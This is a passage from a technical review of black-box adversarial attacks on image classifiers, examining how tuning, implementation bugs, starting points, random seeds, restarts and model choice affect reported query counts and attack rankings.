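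Of the two hand-made schedules, AutoAttack's is clearly ahead on the ImageNet model at 500 queries, but the original is clearly ahead on the CIFAR-10 model at 5,000. Square size could explain the gap at small budgets. By query 450 of a 500-query attack on ImageNet, the original schedule has halved its share eight times and is testing squares 3 pixels wide, while AutoAttack's has halved its share only three times and is still testing squares 71 pixels wide. The original schedule, with the initial share of 0.05 that worked best on an ordinary ResNet-50, is therefore a poor choice for a defended ResNet-50 and a short budget.

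Settings matter less as the query budget grows, because with enough queries an attack tries most of the useful squares even on a badly timed schedule. Over 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, the learned version lowered robust accuracy by an average of 4.29 percentage points more than the better hand-made schedule at 500 queries, but only 0.38 points more at 5,000.

The gap is wider in targeted attacks on undefended models. Yatsura and colleagues gave the original schedule its recommended first share of 0.01. After 2,500 queries on a ResNet-50, the original schedule had moved about 15% of the test pictures to the target label, and the learned version about 50%. The recommended share came from tests with a budget of 100,000 queries. When the schedule shrinks to fit 2,500 queries, the squares are only 4 pixels wide after the first 500. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, however, the learned version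 was very slightly behind at 2,500 and 5,000 queries.

Most of the gain comes from learning the size of the squares. In an ablation on one CIFAR-10 model at 500 queries, learning the size lowered robust accuracy from 80.6% to 76.9%, and learning the colour as well did not change it further. The network that sets the size shrinks the squares more slowly while changes still often help, which a fixed schedule cannot do.

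The colour network picks black and white slightly more often than the other six colours. Squares in these two colours push all three colour channels the same way. In one test, the network picked each about 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all eight colours were equally likely. But using only black and white squares could increase the query count. When Andriushchenko and colleagues did this on ResNet-50, the average rose from 73 queries to 129.

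### Who gets tuned

Researchers usually know their own attack better than its rivals and have more reason to find good settings for it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten first shares for their attack on ResNet-50, one of the three models in their main comparison, and picked the best. But they ran most rival attacks at the settings suggested for those attacks.

Their sensitivity test shows a limit to how much this could have helped. On ResNet-50, Square Attack would have needed fewer queries than Bandits (727) and DFO-CMA (270) with any of the ten values. SignHunter, which has no settings to tune, averaged 129, so Square Attack's lead over it does depend on choosing a reasonable value.

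Better settings don't always make other attacks competitive with Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned both Bandits and SimBA before testing them on an adversarially trained MNIST model with an l2 bound of 2. The model still labelled 80.1% of the pictures correctly under Bandits and 87.6% under SimBA, compared with 16.7% under Square Attack. In the targeted l2 test on Inception v3, however, SimBA-DCT with its tuned step size (25.5%) and Bandits with its untargeted settings (24.5%) both had lower failure rates than Square Attack (33.5%).

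Ma and colleagues took more care over one rival, NES, which they tuned separately for untargeted and targeted attacks to get its highest success rate. Their targeted version starts from a picture of the target class and gradually tightens the bound, so it has extra settings for the initial distance and the speed of tightening. Their own attack builds on Bandits, and they used Bandits' values for every setting the two share. This is a good way to keep differences in tuning from affecting a comparison, but it works only when the new attack extends an old one.

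The choice of surrogate models is also a setting for attacks that use them. *TransferBench* describes earlier evaluations of such attacks as "systematically biased" because they tested only overly optimistic scenarios.

Published counts rarely include the queries that researchers use for tuning. If the ten values on ResNet-50 each took at least 73 queries per picture on 1,000 pictures, the search took at least 730,000 queries. An attacker who ran that search and then attacked 1,000 new pictures would have to add 730 queries per picture to the 73 for the attack itself. Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise write that even an approximate search against an unknown target would be "prohibitively expensive". An attacker could copy their value of 0.05, but it might not suit a different target.

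One remedy is to tune every attack on every model. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, did this for white-box attacks, which have access to the model's gradient. They tried up to 96 settings per attack with five repetitions each, so C&W, the most heavily tuned attack, ran 480 times on every picture. They reported the best setting for each model and each number of queries.

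They also found that changing C&W's learning rate by a factor of ten from its best value reduced its performance by almost 50%. Using one setting for all models, instead of one per model, reduced performance by 16% beyond the loss from trying fewer settings and repetitions. Their own attack's performance fell by less than 15% when they changed its main setting by a factor of a hundred. These percentages may not apply to black-box attacks, which have to estimate information that C&W gets exactly from the model.

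Tuning per model makes a comparison fairer, but it also changes the question. Write T(s) for the average query count with settings s, s₀ for the defaults, C for the queries used in tuning and N for the number of pictures the attacker goes on to attack. A paper could report any of these:

**default settings: T(s₀)**

**best settings, tuning free: the smallest T(s) over all s**

**best settings, tuning paid for: the smallest T(s) over all s, plus C/N**

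The count with default settings applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the target. If the defaults suit model A better than model B, B will look more robust, even when a small change to the settings would make the two equally easy to fool. Taking the smallest T(s) removes this bias, but it applies to an attacker who already knows the best settings. Adding C/N covers an attacker who has to find them, and the count then depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to fool.

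For their curves, Brendel and colleagues choose the best setting separately at each number of queries. The best setting for 10 queries may differ from the best for 1,000, so a single run may not be able to match the whole curve.

### The same attack in different code

Two groups can get different counts from the same attack with the same settings. The table compares the results of Andriushchenko and colleagues with those of Wang, who also used the suggested settings, 1,000 ImageNet pictures, an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the average query count, followed by the failure rate.

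| Attack | Run by | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 197, 0.3% | 73, 0.0% | 31, 0.0% |
| Square Attack | Wang | 217, 0.5% | 78, 0.0% | 31, 0.0% |
| Bandits | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 957, 3.4% | 727, 1.4% | 394, 2.0% |
| Bandits | Wang | 1,339, 8.4% | 854, 3.4% | 596, 4.6% |

The averages for Square Attack agree to within about 10%. For Bandits, Wang's averages are 17% to 51% higher, and Wang's failure rates are more than twice as high. Wang gives no reason for the difference.

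In one case, researchers traced the cause to the published code for Bandits. Before an attack begins, the code checks which pictures the classifier labels correctly, since only those count. ImageNet classifiers usually take standardized pictures, meaning that software has subtracted an average colour and divided the result by a typical spread. The Bandits code skipped this step during the check, so it chose the pictures that the classifier labelled correctly without standardization, which are not the same ones it labels correctly in normal use.

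Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected the error and ran Bandits again. Its average on Inception v3 fell from the original paper's 1,117 queries to 957, and its failure rate on VGG-16-BN fell from 8.4% to 2.0%. Under l2, the Inception average fell from 1,858 to 1,486 and the VGG failure rate from 17.2% to 10.2%. The new runs used 1,000 pictures where the original paper had used 10,000, so chance may account for part of the change in the averages, but the fall from 8.4% to 2.0% is too large to be due to chance.

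The figures in the ablation that compared Bandits with NES are also uncorrected. NES presumably ran on the same wrongly chosen pictures, so that comparison may still hold. But comparing the published 1,117 with another attack's corrected count unfairly favors the other attack.

### Pictures that a service would never receive

Some errors affect a whole field in the same way. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, which they published at a workshop in 2025, argue that common mistakes make attacks look more efficient than they are against cloud services. They name SimBA, Bandits, Square Attack and several papers from 2024 and 2025 among the work affected. They describe three mistakes:

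- **Ignoring image encoding.** Researchers add the perturbation directly to the numbers that enter the network. A cloud service typically receives a JPEG file, and JPEG compression can discard part of the perturbation.
- **Perturbing after resizing.** Researchers first shrink the photograph to the network's input size and then attack the small version. An outsider doesn't know that size and has to perturb the full photograph, which usually has far more pixels to search.
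- **Sending impossible pixel values.** A network on a local computer accepts colour values below 0 or above 255, but a cloud service does not. Bandits doesn't clip its pictures to the valid range, so some of its successes may rely on pictures that nobody could send.

The reasons for testing locally are mostly money and time. Wu and colleagues put the price of a cloud service at about $1 per 1,000 queries, so attacking 1,000 pictures with a budget of 1,000 queries each can cost $1,000. A service takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer a query, while a local model can answer more than 100 queries per second. The 730,000 queries for tuning Square Attack would take between 4 and 17 days if the attacker sent them to the service one at a time.

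To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues built an open-source classification service, DeepAPI, which applies the perturbation before encoding and resizing. They compared attacks on local models with attacks through a cloud interface, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries. Through the interface, Square Attack succeeded less often and needed more queries, and Bandits' success rate fell sharply. SimBA's results hardly changed, but it had succeeded on only about 5% of the pictures to begin with.

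Wu and colleagues attribute the result for Bandits to how resizing works. Bilinear resizing computes each pixel of the small picture from at most four pixels of the large one. If a service shrinks a photograph from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224 this way without smoothing it first, it uses at most about 200,000 of the million pixels. The other 80% don't affect the label, so their gradient is zero and probes that change them reveal nothing.

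For Square Attack, they cite the larger space it has to search. The striped start may also be less effective, because resizing can blend neighbouring one-pixel stripes.

The service can be considered a different target from the network that researchers attack locally, even if the classifier is the same, because an outsider's queries also pass through the decoder and the resizing step. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, argues that earlier surveys overlooked such differences in what the attacker knows and can do, even though these differences strongly affect which attacks are possible in practice. The extra steps hurt Bandits much more than SimBA, so the ratio between two attacks' query counts on a local network may not hold for the same network behind a service.

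## How much do the starting point and the random seed change the count?

Square Attack needs far fewer queries when it starts from the one-pixel stripes, which resizing can blend. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the difference by trying other starts and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. The runs below are untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an l-infinity bound of 0.05, and all of them fooled the model on every picture.

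| Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| Uniform random noise | 91 | 26 |

Starting from vertical stripes instead of noise lowers the average query count by a fifth and the median by more than half. The median falls more because it depends on pictures of ordinary difficulty, where a good start can remove most of the search, while the average depends mainly on hard pictures, which need a long search from any start. When the updates were scattered pixels with independent signs, the stripes cut the median from 132 queries to 48 but left the average almost unchanged (401 with stripes, 393 with noise).

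The stripes have an even larger effect on VGG-16-BN, where the median is 1 query. Each run's first query is the striped picture itself, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the counted pictures. The remaining pictures raise the average to 31. If exactly half of the pictures took one query, the other half took 61 on average.

The effect of the striped start depends on the bound. At 4/255, the stripes are about a third as strong, and the median query count rises from 1 to 115 for VGG and from 11 to 213 for ResNet-50. For VGG, this means the start alone fools the model on fewer than half of the pictures.

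Under l2, the start matters much less. On ResNet-50 with an l2 bound of 5, Square Attack's usual l2 start, a 5 by 5 grid of tiles, gave an average of 616 queries and a median of 170. Vertical stripes gave 655 and 186, uniform noise 660 and 187, and Gaussian noise 696 and 189. This is likely because stripes covering the whole picture can change each value by only 5/√150,528, or about 0.013, which is a quarter of what the l-infinity bound allows.

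The result for Gaussian noise also looks slightly worse than it is. It failed on 0.4% of pictures, compared with 0.7% for the grid, so its average includes about three more hard pictures per thousand. If each took 9,000 queries, they would raise the average by about 25 queries.

### Three kinds of start for a decision-based attack

HopSkipJump and its relatives can get their first misclassified picture in several ways.

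For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues blend the original picture with uniform noise and raise the share of noise until the label changes. This needs only that picture and a few queries. It doesn't suit a targeted attack, because the attacker can't choose which wrong label the noise produces.

In targeted runs, the attack starts from a random test picture of the target class, which is usually far from the original. If two photographs differ by 0.3 in a typical colour value, the l2 distance between them is 0.3 × √150,528, or about 116. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median distance was 71.99 for targeted attacks and 9.75 for untargeted ones, though part of this gap exists because the targeted goal is harder. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the gap nearly closes with enough queries. The targeted and untargeted medians were 2.53 and 0.56 after 1,000 queries, but 0.21 and 0.13 after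 20,000.

An attacker with a surrogate model can start from an adversarial example for the surrogate, as CISA does. If that example lies within the bound and also fools the target, the attack takes one query. If it doesn't fool the target, the attacker can continue in the same direction until the label changes.

The flat-boundary approximation gives a rough value for such a start. If the surrogate's direction has cosine α with the perpendicular to the boundary, the label changes at a distance of h/α, where h is the distance to the nearest misclassified picture. An attacker without a surrogate reaches a distance of about 1.25 × h × √(d/N) with N probes. Setting the two equal gives

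**probes saved ≈ 1.56 × α² × d**

With 150,528 colour values, a cosine of 0.1 saves about 2,350 probes and a cosine of 0.01 saves only about 24. These savings are counted up to the point where both attackers are equally far from the original. After that, the search is the same for both if the boundary is flat, but on a curved boundary they may end up in different places.

### How a poor start traps the search

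Chen and colleagues warn that HopSkipJump may get trapped in a bad local minimum if it starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class. A bad local minimum is a misclassified picture that is closer to the original than the misclassified pictures around it, but is not the closest one overall.

The attack's convergence proof allows for this. It assumes a smooth boundary and access to the true gradient, and shows that the attack approaches a point where the line from the original picture meets the boundary at a right angle. If the boundary is flat, the only such point is the nearest misclassified picture, but a curved boundary can have several, and the start influences which one the attack finds.

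A starting point that leaves the attack stuck is worse for the query count than one that only slows it down. Suppose an attack that starts from one picture of a dog comes within a distance of 0.9 after 9,000 queries and levels off at 0.6, but levels off at 1.1 when it starts from another picture of a dog. At a threshold of 0.9, the attack succeeds after 9,000 queries from the first picture and never succeeds from the second, whatever the budget. At a threshold of 1.2, it succeeds from both.

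Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, demonstrated the problem on a toy model whose inputs consist of two numbers, z₁ and z₂. Its decision boundary is the curve

**z₂ = (z₁ − 2)(z₁ − 1)²(z₁ + 1)³**

Points above the curve belong to the target class, and the original point lies below it. The curve dips near z₁ = 0.1 and z₁ = 1.7 and forms a ridge between them at z₁ = 1. An attack that has settled in the worse dip must move away from the original point before it can reach the better one.

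In this example, three attacks each ran 100,000 times from the same starting point with different seeds. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the closest point of the target class, and HopSkipJump found it in 2.5% of runs. HopSkipJump's first step away from the boundary is as long as its current distance from the original, which may be how it sometimes crossed the ridge. All three attacks could find the closest point from a different starting point.

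A result on a two-dimensional curve is weak evidence about photographs, where an attack has far more directions in which to escape. Vo and colleagues therefore also attacked all 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, aiming each at all nine wrong classes. This gave 90,000 pairs of an original and a starting picture, and each pair had a budget of 50,000 queries. They called a pair hard for an attack if the attack did not get within a chosen l2 distance of the original, such as 0.9. Hard pairs were more common for some combinations of classes than for others. In one example, with a car as the original and dog as the target class, the attacks that estimate gradients got no closer with double the budget, 100,000 queries.

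One experiment tested the effect of the starting picture separately from the rest of the pair by replacing it with ten others in each of 100 hard pairs for each set of attacks. The final distance varied widely between starts for the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. On pairs that were not hard, the attacks gave similar results.

A starting picture that suits one attack may not suit another. For one picture of a car, the Boundary Attack ended closer to the original when it began from the first of two dog pictures, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better from the second. Giving every attack the same starting picture makes a comparison more controlled, but it can still favour one attack on a particular picture. Averaging over several starts reduces this problem.

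### Getting out of a trap

RamBoAttack, the attack that Vo and colleagues propose, begins with HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT and changes method when progress slows. On CIFAR-10, it checks progress about every 400 or 500 queries. If the distance has fallen by less than 0.01 since the last check, it switches to a random search called BlockDescent:

1. Pick one or more small blocks at random, each 3 by 3 pixels in one colour channel.
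2. Move every value in these blocks towards its value in the original by a fixed amount.
3. If the new picture is no closer to the original, discard it without a query.
4. Otherwise query it, and keep it if the model still gives the target label.

After each pass over the picture, the attack changes the values by a smaller amount. When BlockDescent also slows down, the attack returns to gradient estimation with Sign-OPT for the final refinement.

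BlockDescent can escape because it doesn't need an estimate of which way the boundary faces. It can restore most of the original car while leaving the few patches that make the model label the picture "dog". In hard cases, the remaining changes were concentrated in the regions that mattered most to how the model labeled the starting picture. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT spread their changes over the whole picture.

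At distance thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1, RamBoAttack had about a tenth as many hard pairs as HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT. At 0.7, it had about half as many. The table shows a smaller test on 900 targeted CIFAR-10 pairs, chosen so that every class appeared equally often. RamBoAttack has two versions, which begin with different attacks.

| Attack | 25,000 queries: average distance | Median distance | Within 0.3 | 50,000 queries: average distance | Median distance | Within 0.3 |
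|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.674 | 0.499 | 22.6% | 0.399 | 0.319 | 45.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.507 | 0.296 | 50.8% | 0.460 | 0.273 | 55.3% |
| Sign-OPT | 0.526 | 0.286 | 53.6% | 0.420 | 0.267 | 59.1% |
| RamBoAttack, from HopSkipJump | 0.336 | 0.283 | 54.0% | 0.300 | 0.260 | 59.9% |
| RamBoAttack, from Sign-OPT | 0.363 | 0.282 | 54.1% | 0.306 | 0.261 | 60.1% |

RamBoAttack's average distance is much lower than HopSkipJump's, but their medians are almost the same because only a minority of pairs have a serious trap. Escaping from traps also barely changes the success rate at a threshold of 0.3. For example, if HopSkipJump stalls at a distance of 1.2 and RamBoAttack reaches 0.5, both fail. Reporting only the median query count at this threshold would therefore leave out nearly all of RamBoAttack's advantage.

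On ImageNet, the median distances after 50,000 queries also differed, at 3.92 and 3.84 for the two versions of RamBoAttack, 4.87 for HopSkipJump and 5.87 for Sign-OPT. At a distance threshold of 4, the median query count is therefore at most 50,000 for both versions of RamBoAttack and more than 50,000 for the other two attacks.

Some of the tests favour RamBoAttack because they use pairs on which the other attacks had already failed. Vo and colleagues checked this by collecting 115 pairs that were hard for RamBoAttack, and the other attacks did worse on those too. They also repeated the test with ten starting pictures on a balanced set of pairs, and RamBoAttack's results again varied less with the start. The benefit seems mostly confined to targeted attacks, since in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 RamBoAttack performed about as well as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump.

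### The same attack with ten seeds

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack with ten seeds on 1,000 pictures. The seed fixes the positions and colours of the squares and the colours of the stripes in the starting picture. Changing the seed therefore changes the start too, although the start is always striped in the l-infinity runs. A picture 224 pixels wide has 224 stripes with three colour channels each, so its start involves 672 random signs.

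The table shows the mean over the ten runs, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Target model | Bound | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | l-infinity, 0.05 | 72 ± 2 | 11 ± 1 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | l2, 5 | 638 ± 12 | 163 ± 8 |
| Adversarially trained network (MNIST) | l-infinity, 0.3 | 299 ± 47 | 52 ± 7 |
| Adversarially trained network (MNIST) | l2, 2 | 1,454 ± 71 | 742 ± 78 |

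On ResNet-50, the random seed changes the average query count by 2% to 3%. SignHunter averaged 129 queries under l-infinity, and the seed's effect is far too small to explain Square Attack's lead over it.

Chance can explain some smaller differences. If two versions of an attack each run once and each average has a standard deviation of 2, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The 18-query difference between vertical stripes and noise is more than six times that. The one-query difference between random squares and noise is too small to show that either is better. The schedule change that Wang considers a slight improvement saved about 4 queries on ResNet-50, which could easily be chance.

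The l2 starting points are hard to rank from a single run. In the ablation, which used one run, the usual grid averaged 616 queries and the stripes averaged 655. Over ten seeds, the grid averaged 638, or 22 more than in the ablation. If both tests used similar images, more than half of the grid's 39-query lead over the stripes came from a favourable seed.

### What the seed does to one picture

An average over 1,000 pictures hides most of the effect of the seed, because lucky and unlucky runs cancel out. To recover the effect on one picture, write σᵢ for the standard deviation of the query count on picture i over many seeds. If the runs on different pictures are independent, the average over n pictures has the variance

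**s² = (1 / n²) × Σ σᵢ²**

Rearranging this gives

**typical σ = s × √n**

where "typical" means the root mean square over the pictures. Differences between pictures don't enter the formula, provided all ten runs use the same pictures.

For ResNet-50 under l-infinity, s is 2. The model labels about 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so n is about 760 if the 1,000 pictures included ones it mislabels, and 1,000 if they did not. The typical spread is therefore 55 to 63 queries, not much less than the average count of 72. Two runs on the same picture with different seeds would typically differ by about 80 queries. This makes a count from one run on one picture nearly useless for comparing attacks, even though the average over 1,000 pictures is precise.

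For the MNIST network under l-infinity, s is 47. The model still labelled 87.0% of the pictures correctly after the attack, so the attack succeeded on at most 130 pictures, or about 115 if the model had already mislabelled 15 of them. That puts the typical spread between 500 and 540 queries, eight or nine times as large as on ResNet-50. The larger spread explains part of the increase in s from 2 to 47, and averaging over fewer pictures explains the rest.

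These figures are rough. The published standard deviation of 2 could have been 1.5 to 2.5 before rounding, which widens the range for ResNet-50 to 41 to 79 queries. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is also uncertain by about a quarter. If all pictures in a run shared the same random squares, their counts would tend to rise and fall together, and multiplying by √n would overstate the spread for one picture.

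A root mean square also gives most weight to the pictures with the largest spread. Half of the ResNet-50 pictures need about 11 queries or fewer, and the seed probably changes the count by only a few queries for many of these.

On MNIST, a single picture may account for much of the spread. Suppose the attack fools one picture after 5,000 queries with one seed and fails on it with another. Only the first seed's average then includes that picture, which changes the average over about 115 successes by roughly 40 queries. This could have happened, because the share of pictures that the model still labelled correctly varied by 0.1 percentage points between seeds, or one picture in 1,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that on a more robust model, a lucky start or lucky updates can have more influence on the query count. The two explanations are compatible, because luck matters most for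 pictures near the limit of what the attack can fool.

### When to start again

If the seed matters so much for one picture, an attacker might abandon a slow run and start again with a new seed. Whether this saves queries depends on how T is distributed over seeds for that picture. If every attempt stops after c queries, the expected total is

**(average queries used per attempt) / (share of attempts that succeed within c queries)**

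Suppose half of all runs succeed at query 100 and the other half take 10,000 queries because they get stuck. Without restarts, the average is 5,050 queries. With a restart after every 100 queries, half of the attempts succeed, so the average is 200.

Restarts make no difference if every query has the same chance of success, because a new run is no more likely to succeed than the old one. They do harm if the attack makes steady progress. For example, if every run takes between 800 and 1,000 queries, an attack that restarts after every 500 never succeeds.

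Changing the seed may also not be enough. In the toy example, an attacker who kept restarting HopSkipJump from the same point would need 40 runs on average to find the best solution, and with Sign-OPT might never find it. Changing the starting point helps more in such cases, but the attacker cannot tell in advance which start is good. Trying all ten starting pictures with Vo and colleagues' budget would take 500,000 queries per original picture.

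The benefit of restarting PGD, the white-box attack, varies between models. On the adversarially trained MNIST network with an l2 bound of 2, Andriushchenko and colleagues report accuracies of 79.6% after one run, 67.4% after ten and 59.8% after a hundred. If every picture had the same one-in-five chance of being misclassified in each run, ten runs would have left an accuracy of about 10%. Most of the pictures that survived the first run must therefore have had a much lower chance of being misclassified. Square Attack reduced the accuracy to 16.7% in a single run, so changing the attack lowered accuracy far more than repeating PGD did.

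Restarts worked much better against clean logit pairing, a defence that had already been broken. On MNIST, PGD cut the model's accuracy to 62.4% in one run and to 4.1% with 10,000 restarts. Gradient masking is a likely reason, since it can leave only a few starting points from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, cut accuracy to 6.1% in a single run of up to 20,000 queries.

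Square Attack also needed restarts to get its best results on adversarially trained MNIST models. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it 50 times on each picture, with 20,000 queries per run, and counted a success if any run fooled the model. On one model, the attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% achieved by the best white-box attack at the time. On another, trained with a method called TRADES, it reduced accuracy to 92.58%, beating the previous best of 93.33%.

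A picture that survives all 50 runs uses a million queries. With 10,000 test pictures and an accuracy of 88.25%, the survivors alone use about 8.8 billion queries. These would cost $8.8 million at the cloud service price that Wu and colleagues give, $1 per 1,000 queries. Running that many queries is feasible for researchers who test a defence on their own computers, but hardly feasible for an outsider.

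Square Attack scales its schedule to the query budget, so one run of a million queries would be a different attack from 50 runs of 20,000. The long run would keep its first square size for 1,000 queries, and each short run for only 20. The restart rule is therefore one of the attack's settings, and the query count has to include failed runs. If two runs of 20,000 queries fail on an image and a third succeeds after 4,000, the query count for that image is 44,000.

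## Do different attacks agree on which models and images are harder to fool?

The query count depends on the attack, its settings, its starting point and its seed as well as on the model. The ranking of models by query count might still depend only on the models. For example, a slow attack might need 900 queries on model A and 400 on model B, and a fast one 90 and 40, so model A would be harder to fool with either attack.

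In this invented example, the two attacks give the same ratio as well as the same order, since A takes 2.25 times as many queries as B with either. This happens whenever the count is a product:

**T = (difficulty of the model) × (slowness of the attack)**

If real counts followed this rule, researchers could compare models with any single attack. With real attacks, the order of the models may instead stay the same while the ratios between their query counts change, or even the order may change.

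### Five attacks on three models

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared five score-based attacks, which allows a first test of whether attacks agree. The table shows the average query counts for untargeted attacks with an l-infinity bound of 0.05, and now includes Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN | Inception ÷ VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 727 | 394 | 2.4 |
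| DFO-CMA | 630 | 270 | 219 | 2.9 |
| DFO-Diagonal CMA | 424 | 417 | 211 | 2.0 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 129 | 95 | 5.0 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 | 6.4 |

All five attacks need the most queries on Inception v3, fewer on ResNet-50 and the fewest on VGG. If each attack ordered the three models at random, the chance of all five orders matching would be 1 in 1,296. The attacks aren't fully independent, though, because they share some ideas, and for DFO-Diagonal CMA the gap between Inception v3 and ResNet-50 is only 7 queries. But the order stays the same if every failed image counts as 10,000 queries, and that gap then widens to 112 queries (644 on Inception v3 and 532 on ResNet-50).

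The attacks agree much less on how much harder one model is to fool than another. Inception takes twice as many queries as VGG with DFO-Diagonal CMA and more than six times as many with Square Attack.

Some disagreement of this kind arises because the attacks' averages cover different images. Under an l2 bound of 5, the average query count on Inception is 2.9 times that on VGG for Square Attack and 1.4 times for SimBA-DCT. Over the images that these two attacks and Bandits all fooled, the ratios are 1.6 and 1.5. However, using only these shared images makes the comparison between the models less fair. SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images on Inception and only 7.9% on VGG, so the shared set leaves out many more of Inception's hard images.

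Different attacks may also rank the models in the same order for a reason other than robustness. Inception v3 takes larger images than the other two models, with 1.8 times as many colour values. Random directions align less well with the gradient when there are more values, which could raise the query count for several attacks.

### Dividing the spread between attack and model

Taking logarithms turns the product rule into a sum, with a remainder for whatever the rule misses:

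**log T = overall level + effect of the attack + effect of the model + remainder**

The geometric mean of all 15 counts is 251 queries. For individual attacks, the mean is 650 for Bandits, 334 for each of the two DFO attacks, 179 for SignHunter and 76 for Square Attack. For individual models, it is 473 for Inception, 238 for ResNet-50 and 140 for VGG.

The product rule predicts each count from these levels. For Square Attack on VGG, it predicts 76 × 140 / 251 = 42 queries, and the measured average is 31. The largest error is for DFO-Diagonal CMA on Inception, with 629 queries predicted and 424 measured.

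In this table, the attack accounts for about 63% of the variation in the 15 log query counts, measured by squared deviations from their mean. The model accounts for 30%, and 6% is left over. Changing the attack therefore changes the count more than changing the model does, but most of the model's effect is common to all five attacks.

The shares depend heavily on which attacks and models the table includes. Without Square Attack, they become 47% for the attack, 43% for the model and 10% for the remainder. Adding a much slower attack, such as NES, would probably increase the attack's share, and adding a much more robust model would increase the model's. All three models are undefended convolutional networks. The averages leave out failures, which range from 0.0% to 3.4% of images.

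With medians instead of averages, the shares are 68%, 23% and 9%, and the attacks no longer all rank the models in the same order. SignHunter's median is lower on ResNet-50 (39 queries) than on VGG (43), although its average is higher on ResNet-50. This reversal is small enough to be chance, since Square Attack's median of 11 queries on ResNet-50 varied by about 1 in the ten-seed test, a similar proportion.

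### Newer architectures

Zheng and colleagues compared five undefended ImageNet models using many more attacks, with an l-infinity bound of 0.03 and a budget of 10,000 queries. They ranked the models by average query count divided by success rate. For most attacks, the hardest models were ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were easier, which agrees with the five-attack table.

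Inception v3's position depends more on the attack. It was at least as hard to fool as the two newer models under Sign-OPT, Bandits, AdvFlow and Parsimonious, among others. These exceptions come from several types of attack. Sign-OPT uses only labels, Bandits estimates gradients from scores, AdvFlow draws perturbations from a generative model, and Parsimonious changes blocks of pixels on a grid that it gradually refines.

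Zheng and colleagues suggest that the shape of the decision boundary makes some models harder to fool. They drew the boundaries on a two-dimensional slice through three random images. The regions for different labels looked fragmented for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 and more continuous for the other three models. This is weak evidence that boundary shape is the cause, because such a slice can miss nearly all the directions in which an attack might move.

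The ratio they use can also hide large differences. An average of 500 queries with a 50% success rate gives the same ratio, 1,000, as an average of 1,000 queries with a 100% success rate, but in the first case the attack failed on half of the images after using its whole query budget.

### Hard images

On ResNet-50, Zheng and colleagues found some images on which all attacks failed or needed a great many queries. They plotted the decision boundaries around images from the hardest 30% and around easier ones. The hard images lay far from any boundary, while the easy ones were close to one or had several other categories around them. This fits the flat-boundary approximation, in which the distance a decision-based attack reaches after a given number of queries is proportional to the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified one.

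In the l2 results of Andriushchenko and colleagues, images that resisted one attack also tended to take another attack more queries. On Inception, Square Attack averaged 352 queries on the images where Bandits and SimBA-DCT also succeeded. The failure rates imply that it averaged roughly 1,900 to 2,800 queries, or five to eight times as many, on the images where it succeeded but at least one of the other two failed.

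Targeted decision-based attacks agree less, because one attack can get stuck from a poor starting image when another does not. An image that is hard for black-box attacks may be easy for an attacker who knows the model's gradient. Zheng and colleagues point out that PGD can succeed on images where NES fails or needs many more queries, because PGD computes the gradient that NES has to estimate.

When Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet pictures to sides between 32 and 400 pixels, every attack failed more often on the small ones. With an l-infinity bound of 0.03, a perturbation can have an l2 length of 11.6 on a picture 224 pixels wide, but only 1.7 on one 32 pixels wide. So although gradients are easier to estimate when there are fewer colour values, as described earlier, an attack can have a better direction on a small picture and still not have enough room to reach the boundary.

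Averaging over a large set of images mostly evens out the differences between them. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the count for one randomly chosen image lies between 0 and 10,000, so its standard deviation is at most 5,000. The standard deviation of the average over 1,000 independently chosen images is smaller by a factor of √1,000, which makes it at most about 158 queries. This fits the benchmark, where average counts were stable across random selections of images and the attacks kept the same relative order.

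### A model that only some attacks can break

All the models so far were undefended. On defended models, two attacks can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model is robust. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network under an l2 bound, although it had been trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel. Each black-box attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the share of images that the network still labelled correctly.

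| l2 bound | SignHunter | SimBA | Bandits | Square Attack | PGD, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 95.9% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 16.7% | 59.8% |
| 2.5 | 94.9% | 75.8% | 32.4% | 2.4% | 36.0% |
| 3.0 | 93.8% | 58.1% | 12.5% | 0.6% | 12.7% |

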